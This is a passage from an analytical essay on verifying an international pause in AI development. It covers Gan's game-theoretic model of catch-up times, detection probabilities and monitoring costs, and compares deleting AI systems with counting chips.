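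In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, for example by copying published methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, and in the end only its own slower research carries it forward. Let G be the gap between the two, a the speed of the follower's own research, and d the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month. If a and d stay constant, the follower draws level with a halted leader after

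ln(1 + dG/a) / d months.

Gan's model assumes, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a six-month lead lasts twelve months. This implies that dG/a is about 3.9, which means that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

Now suppose that both countries stop improving their AI but go on building data centres. The gap between their AIs stays the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower began to cheat at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it began after one year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74. The leader would have less time to respond although its visible lead had not changed. It is as if the 2015 agreement had frozen Iran's stock of uranium but let it go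 on installing centrifuges.

Gan then asks when each country would rather keep the agreement than cheat. The outcome is worth 2.5 to a country if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country resumes its own programme and both race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which is less than the value of complying when p is above about 0.32.

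A one-in-three chance of detection is therefore enough to deter cheating in this example. The figure in the earlier bargaining model was much higher, at 0.89, because it was the chance of detection needed to persuade a threatened state to wait, while Gan's is the chance needed to make its rival prefer to comply. A country that relied on Gan's threshold would still have to accept that about two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed if anyone made them.

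The shorter the catch-up time, the more often inspectors must look to keep the chance of detection at 0.32, which raises the cost of monitoring. The table gives Gan's results for a 36-month pause. Cooperation is worthwhile only while its value to each country, after monitoring costs, is above the 1.0 that the country would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
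|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The value falls to 1.0 when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into Plan A's planned five-year pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay them enough to do it.

### What drives the date

Gan describes all these figures as an illustrative scenario and admits that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, from which the four payoffs come. The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, close to the end of what the model can cover, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. The date would come forward to month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme after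 an alarm, or if computing power doubled every three months.

In the model, the catch-up time shrinks only because chips accumulate during the pause, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop it from shrinking. Gan treats the growth of computing as given, but a government negotiating a real agreement would not have to. The obstacle would be commercial, since the same chips serve paying customers.

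Another important assumption is that the follower is weak and depends on the leader. If the follower had as much computing as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the countries could not reach an agreement at the basic cost of monitoring. Gan also holds the leader's opportunity to cheat fixed. If the follower's time to respond to a cheating leader shrank as well, the date could fall to month 12.4.

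Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes its frozen systems. This may overstate the danger, because in the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but a leader that restarted on schedule would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The assumption makes sense if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage, for example through a cyberattack.

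The weakest part of the argument may be the threat to resume racing. The figures of 2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6 are based on a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe from a race. In the scenario that supplies Gan's other figures, the risk is 80 per cent, and a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its threat would not be credible, so no amount of inspection would deter the rival. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause had made a race survivable enough, and cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

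In one remedy Gan finds, the agreement requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check it. This would make cooperation safer and therefore worth more to each country. In the basic example, it postpones the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### Deleting systems or counting chips

An agreement to pause leaves both sides with the AI systems they already have, and by 2035 those systems may do much of the research on their successors. In Gan's model, a system at the top of the scale makes research ten times as fast as one at the bottom, with the same chips. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the better system could match the weaker one's pace with a hundredth of the chips. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but it illustrates how a small hidden data centre could be a minor threat early in the development of AI and a serious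 one later.

If breakout times are that short, stopping new training may not be enough, and an agreement might have to require each side to delete its most capable systems. A cheat would then have to train a new system, much as a state that has closed its enrichment plant would have to build another. Removing only the ability to do AI research would be less disruptive, but the experiments on unlearning give little reason to think the removal would last. The ability also overlaps with ordinary programming, which both countries would want to keep.

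Inspectors would find it very hard to verify that a country had deleted an AI model, because a model is a file and a copy works as well as the original. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it uses up nothing that inspectors could measure. Even a country that deleted every copy could train another model in less time than the first one took, because its researchers would remember how they had built it.

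The best reply is that a hidden file does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes chips. Barnett and Scher (2025) favour focusing on chips in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They want governments to first build what they call an "Off Switch", the means to monitor and restrict this work, so that a halt could begin whenever there was the political will. Outsiders can see much of today's AI development because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips.

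Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, and they also leave open which computing would need monitoring after a halt began. Inspectors can find a hall with a hundred thousand chips much more easily than a room with a thousand. If better systems reduce the number of chips that dangerous research needs, inspectors will have to account for smaller and smaller sites. As in South Africa, they would have to show that nothing was missing from a country's declaration. Counting chips therefore works best if it starts early, while the important work still needs many of them, and if the agreement also limits how many each side may add.

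Neither approach deals with models that developers have already published. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, tended to lag only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues expected open models to keep spreading dangerous capabilities a few months after the leading models had them. At that pace, a capability that one company forgoes today could be on private computers around the world within a year.

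The lag might lengthen if the leading developers stopped, because developers of open models also learn from the leaders, and by Gan's reasoning a follower slows down once there is nothing new to copy. But two governments that agreed to delete their strongest systems would have to do so before anyone published the weights of a comparable model, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.
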